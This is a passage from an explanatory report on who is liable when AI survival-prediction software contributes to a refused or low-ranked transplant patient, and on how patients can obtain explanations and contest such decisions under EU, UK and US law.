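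Developers can also use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. In an opinion post on KevinMD (2026), a former independent medical examiner describes terms under which clinicians agree that the judgment was theirs alone. Such terms do not bind a patient who never signed them, but they may determine whether the clinician or the vendor pays for her claim.

### Europe's new product liability rules

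The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for death or injury caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive helps patients in four main ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
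- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely. The company can rebut the presumption.
- The company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.
- The company owes the patient full compensation even if someone else's act also contributed to the harm.

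The last rule matters most for physician oversight because a developer could not reduce what it owed the patient by arguing that a physician should have caught the error. The developer might still recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law.

Under the directive, a company can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. The definition of a manufacturer includes organisations that develop a product for their own use, which could cover a hospital that built its own survival model. But putting a product into service means using it in the course of a commercial activity, and a public hospital could argue that its work is not commercial. A court might also decide that software did not "cause" an injury when its advice led people to withhold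 treatment.

These rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so most software already in use stays under the old law. They also depend on national legislation. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation less than four months before that date. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

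The directive does not help a patient prove that a physician or hospital was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly through rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement among member states. The withdrawal became official that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

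Some politicians want to try again. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the case for new rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided. Italy has already acted alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer when AI harms them (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

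The UK is further behind. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation, open until January 2027, on whether to treat software and AI as products. The commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### The body that sets an allocation rule

Patients have the most difficulty getting damages from the body that decides how to rank them. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not for policy choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. The nonprofit UNOS does not automatically share that immunity. In 2023 a Black kidney patient, Anthony Randall, sued UNOS and his hospital over a formula that had estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same test results. The higher estimates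 could delay when Black patients began to build up waiting time. OPTN had already banned the practice and ordered hospitals to correct affected patients' waiting times.

In England, public bodies are subject to the same basic negligence rules as everyone else, but those rules rarely require anyone to provide a benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant could therefore argue that it did not injure a young patient by offering a liver to someone else.

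Causation would be somewhat easier to investigate when a score ranks patients for a liver than when a patient is refused a place on the waiting list, because statisticians can re-run past rankings with a corrected score and see who would have come first. But each changed offer would alter later rankings, and the transplant centre might have declined the liver anyway. Patients may have more success challenging a rule's lawfulness than seeking compensation for its effects.

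### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a physician to sign off on AI advice could make her the easiest person to sue, even if she had little control. This is the "moral crumple zone" mentioned in the first section, a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but in Elish's account a person protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame.

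One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and the aircraft gave them confusing signals.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues make the same criticism of medicine, arguing that sign-off rules make clinicians the final guarantors of a system's safety, on the fragile assumption that people already short of time can reliably catch its errors. The physician in their thyroid example could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if she overrides a cancer warning that turns out to be correct. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* adds that the usual arrangement can reduce a clinician to a "sense check" while leaving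 her legally accountable for the decision.

The radiology experiments offer some support for this charge, since participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had been right. But that radiologist could look at the scan again. The charge is more convincing when a physician sees only a survival prediction that she cannot check. Negligence law gives her some protection, because the standard is what a reasonable physician would have done in her circumstances. If a court decided that she was entitled to trust the model, she would escape liability, but the patient would need to find someone else to sue.

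Having a named decision-maker can protect patients. A patient usually knows who her physician is, and the physician or hospital usually has insurance. She may not know which company wrote the software or that anyone used it. If physicians could avoid claims by blaming an algorithm, some harmed patients would get no compensation.

In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview study, most participants thought clinicians should ultimately answer for outcomes, although they disagreed about how much responsibility developers and hospitals should share. Patients in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong.

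The juror studies suggest that physicians are often safer from liability when they agree with the software than when they check it and disagree. This casts doubt on the argument that liability gives physicians a reason to check the software carefully. The better argument for liability is that a harmed patient needs someone to claim against, but that doesn't require the physician to bear the whole cost.

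### Proposals for sharing liability

One approach is to hold each party liable for what it controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers be responsible for documenting a system's limits and validating its updates, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for each patient. The AMA's October 2026 framework takes a similar approach.

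Making each defendant pay only for its share of the fault seems fair to the defendants, but it could leave the patient to work out whose mistake harmed her. Courts can avoid that by making everyone at fault liable for the full amount and letting them divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The EU directive allows this between companies responsible for the same defective product. Alternatively, the hospital could compensate the patient for any negligence in its care and then recover what it can from the developer. Because the hospital chooses the software, it could also demand better terms before buying.

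Developers could insure their own products. The AMA has said since 2019 that companies selling autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures, and the maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described earlier, agreed to do so. Companies have less reason to accept liability for software that only advises, since a physician decides whether to follow the advice.

New Zealand has gone furthest in separating compensation from blame. Its public accident scheme covers injuries caused by treatment, including a failure to treat, without requiring proof of negligence. But it excludes injuries caused solely by a decision about how to allocate resources, so a patient passed over for a kidney because someone else had a higher score might receive no compensation.

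### What the 72-year-old would have to prove

Suppose the 72-year-old dies on dialysis two years after the hospital refused to list her, and her family sues in the United States. Their claim against the physician has some strength, because she had found the patient fit but followed the software and signed the refusal without the team decision that KDIGO recommends. If a proper assessment would have led to listing, she followed wrong advice and gave non-standard care, one of the two situations in which Price and colleagues expected liability. The hospital would answer that other competent teams would also have refused the patient.

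The claim against the hospital is probably stronger, because the hospital let one physician decide and chose a cut-off that ignored how much a patient would gain from a transplant. The developer has a good defence if the model's predictions were sound and only the cut-off was wrong. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) took no part in the decision.

All of these claims could still fail on causation. In an ordinary negligence case, the family has to show that she would more likely than not have lived longer if the hospital had acted properly. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that a full team would have listed her, a 50 per cent chance that she would then have received a kidney in time, and an 80 per cent chance that the kidney would have extended her life:

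0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28

On those invented figures, she lost a 28 per cent chance of a longer life, which is well short of the usual standard. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer diagnosis, and his chance of surviving for ten years fell from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim.

Many US states allow patients to claim for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award to the family of a man who had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival before his doctor's negligence. The jury valued his death at $875,000, and the family received 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125. By the same method, the 72-year-old's family would receive 28 per cent of the full amount.

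If a willing living donor raised her chance of receiving a kidney in time from 50 to 95 per cent, the overall chance would be 53 per cent, just enough for a court to award full damages under the ordinary rule.

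## How can a patient find out why they were refused and contest it?

If the hospital refused to list the 72-year-old woman, she can ask for its reasons, ask it to reconsider or go to another hospital. If it listed her but she ranked too low to get an offer, there would be no individual physician's decision to reverse. Her options differ accordingly:

| | Refused a place on the list | Ranked low on the list |
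|---|---|---|
| Whom she can ask | The transplant hospital | Her hospital about her data, and the allocation body about the rule |
| What she can request | Her records, the prediction, the cut-off and the physician's reasons | Her score, the facts behind it and the formula |
| Who can change the result | The hospital's selection team, or another hospital that agrees to list her | For US livers, a review board; otherwise usually only the body that sets the rule |

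### Asking the hospital for reasons

If a US transplant programme evaluates a kidney patient and decides not to list her, Medicare's rules require it to tell her and her dialysis unit. They do not require it to explain how it used software. She can learn more from her medical records, which US privacy law entitles her to see, generally within 30 days. These should include the model's prediction and the physician's notes if the hospital kept them. But her records don't include the model's weights, so she might learn that the model predicted 4.5 years of survival without learning that her age was the main reason.

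A patient can ask the hospital to correct any wrong facts, and ask the selection team to consider her fitness if the model left it out.

### When a score counts as a decision

Patients in the European Union may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If such a decision uses health data, it requires the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Even then, the patient must be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

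A refusal signed by a physician may still count as an automated decision. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, shows that a person's involvement at the end does not always rule this out. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

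The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the borrower would have had no one to ask about the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

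The same reasoning could apply if a company calculated survival predictions and a hospital's physicians nearly always followed them. The hospital's records would be important evidence. If its physicians had listed only 2 of the last 100 patients the model advised against, the prediction would seem to have decided the matter. If they had listed 30, the hospital could more easily argue that they had used their own judgment. The comparison is weaker for a hospital that runs its own model, since it can explain both the prediction and the refusal. No court appears to have applied the ruling to transplant listing.

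*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that most medical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician usually makes the formal decision. The human oversight meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling only partly solves this problem, because a patient would have to show that her physician relied heavily on the score, and the hospital holds most of the evidence.

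The paradox matters less if the physician made the decision herself, because she can then explain why. If the hospital says she decided but cannot produce her reasons, the patient has some evidence that the software decided instead. The patient can also request the personal data the hospital holds about them, including the prediction, whether or not Article 22 applies.

The EU AI Act offers another route, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. As discussed earlier, a public hospital's listing model probably falls under one of those uses, but the right may have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

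### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to let software make significant decisions, provided they offer safeguards. Automated decisions that use health data remain restricted. Without explicit consent, they must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law.

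The new rules apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, which includes using software to predict a person's health. The government can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so doing spot checks or having designed the system is not enough. The guidance also says that decisions about access to medical treatment may be significant.

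A physician could fail these tests, despite signing the decision, if she refused the 72-year-old only because the software advised it. The hospital would then need a legal basis for making an automated decision with health data. It would also have to give the patient information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and arrange a human review if she wanted one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the hospital must act on such a request within one month, or three if the case is complex. A patient's health could decline on dialysis in that time.

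The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A separate code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

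### Telling patients and checking for bias

A patient may not know that a model was involved in the decision. The EU AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a system on its high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. Texas already requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI in a patient's care.

California's rules are narrower. Since 2025, health facilities there have had to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them, so here too human involvement reduces what the patient is entitled to know. The law would not cover a survival prediction that only the physician sees.

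From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers and users of clinical decision support to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could worsen care or access because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Developers must give hospitals information about the training data, how well it represents different groups, and the results of tests for bias. Hospitals must monitor the system's effects.

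The 72-year-old's hospital could therefore have a document showing how few people over 70 were in the training data. But Holland & Knight describes no duty to give patients that document or tell them about the system. SB 503 may lead hospitals to fix a biased model, but it does little to help a patient find out that one affected her.

### Another hospital or an appeals panel

The most practical response to a refusal is often to ask another hospital, which may have different criteria. SRTR, the US transplant registry, publishes figures on each programme's patients, including their ages, so the 72-year-old can look for one that puts people in their seventies on its waiting list. She can also check that it does not use the same model. A second opinion will be more independent if the new team examines her before it sees the first hospital's prediction.

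Since 2011, the UK's National Appeals Panel has considered appeals for liver patients who fall outside the national criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the one making the appeal, and an adult's appeal succeeds if at least four centres support it. The panel considers whether the patient has a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life, how likely they are to die within a year without a transplant, and whether a transplant would relieve a poor quality of life. Non-urgent decisions take five working days. In the most urgent cases, centres must respond within 12 hours.

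The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, about 15 a year, and approved 128 of them, or 86 per cent. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90 per cent of them survived for five years. The 19 adults it turned down were somewhat older, with a median age of 47 compared with 39 for those it approved. But 12 of the 19 had cancer, so the age difference does not show that the panel refused people because of age.

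The high approval rate is also less encouraging than it looks, because only clinicians can submit an appeal. The panel can help when a physician wants to list a patient who does not meet the national criteria. A patient whose own physician has decided against a transplant has no obvious way to reach the panel, and the approval rate does not reflect such cases.

### Contesting a low rank

Approval by the UK panel puts a patient on the list without giving her priority. The controversy over the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) showed that a listed patient may still have no way to challenge her rank.

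In the United States, a transplant programme can ask the National Liver Review Board for a different score if a patient's MELD score does not reflect how urgently she needs a liver, according to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. The reviewers are liver transplant physicians and surgeons from around the country. If they refuse, the programme can appeal to nine randomly selected members of the board, who discuss the case on a conference call. Here too, the patient needs her programme to make the request.

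Kidney patients have no comparable board for EPTS scores. The 72-year-old could calculate her score from OPTN's published formula and ask her hospital to correct any mistakes, such as a wrong dialysis start date. To make her fitness count, she would have to persuade OPTN to change the formula for everyone.

A UK patient might argue that a low TBS rank is itself an automated decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital algorithm that sorts arriving patients by how urgently it predicts they need care. The ICO considers this an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved. The TBS similarly uses personal health data to predict survival, and no clinician reviews the rank of a patient who never reaches the top.

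NHS Blood and Transplant could answer that the law permits its system, or that ranking patients is not deciding to refuse anyone. The ICO also says that software is not making a decision when it applies a simple rule chosen by people, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That argument seems weak for the TBS, which evaluates each patient using many facts, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

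### What a useful explanation contains

An explanation is useful if it helps the patient find a mistake or decide what to do next. In the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to understand which of her personal data the system had used and how. It suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and a company cannot withhold everything as a trade secret. It must show the information it wants to withhold to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

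With invented details, a useful explanation for the 72-year-old would tell her that:

- the model used her age, diagnosis and time on dialysis, but not her heart tests or mobility;
- it predicted 4.5 years of survival, with a margin of error from 3 to 7 years, and the hospital's cut-off is 5 years;
- a patient of 66 with the same history would have passed the cut-off;
- the developers had records of only 40 recipients over 70, so the prediction may be too low for someone as fit as she is;
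- the head of the selection team can list her despite the prediction, and she can ask for a review by a certain date.

She cannot become 66 again, but she learns from the comparison that her age decided the result, which she would need to know to complain of age discrimination. A hospital could hide this by truthfully telling her instead that she would have passed if she had never needed dialysis. It should therefore report the effect of each important factor.

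Patients can more easily find out why they were refused, and contest it, when the decision used a published formula rather than a complex model. Ankolekar warns that methods for explaining complex models can give plausible accounts that do not match how the model reached its output. Too much technical detail can also lead patients to defer to their physician. Hospitals could check whether patients understand an explanation by asking them what the system recommended, how certain it was, what its limits were and what alternatives they had.

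### Do exceptions favour patients with better advocates?

Appeals can be unfair even if the panel treats every appeal equally. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 patients with confident, well-connected families and 50 patients without such families. Half of the first group appeal, but only a tenth of the second group do, and the panel accepts 80 per cent of appeals from each group. The panel corrects 20 mistakes in the first group and 4 in the second, although its approval rates show no bias.

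This objection is stronger against exceptions that change a patient's rank than against appeals of a refusal to list. Moving one patient up the list moves others down, and they have no chance to reply. Listing another patient increases competition for organs, but she is subject to the same allocation rules as everyone else.

Reviewing every refusal automatically would be better than abolishing appeals, because a patient wouldn't have to know that she can appeal or to persuade her physician to help. Abolishing appeals would treat patients more equally than the current system does, but it would leave all 100 mistakes in place.

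Requests for ranking exceptions need to be judged by common standards. Until 2019, regional boards reviewed requests for exceptions to the US liver score, and their approval rates differed, so a patient's chances could depend on where she lived. The national board that replaced them uses shared guidance for common exceptions. If many requests give the same reason, OPTN can also change the score, which helps patients whose doctors never requested an exception.
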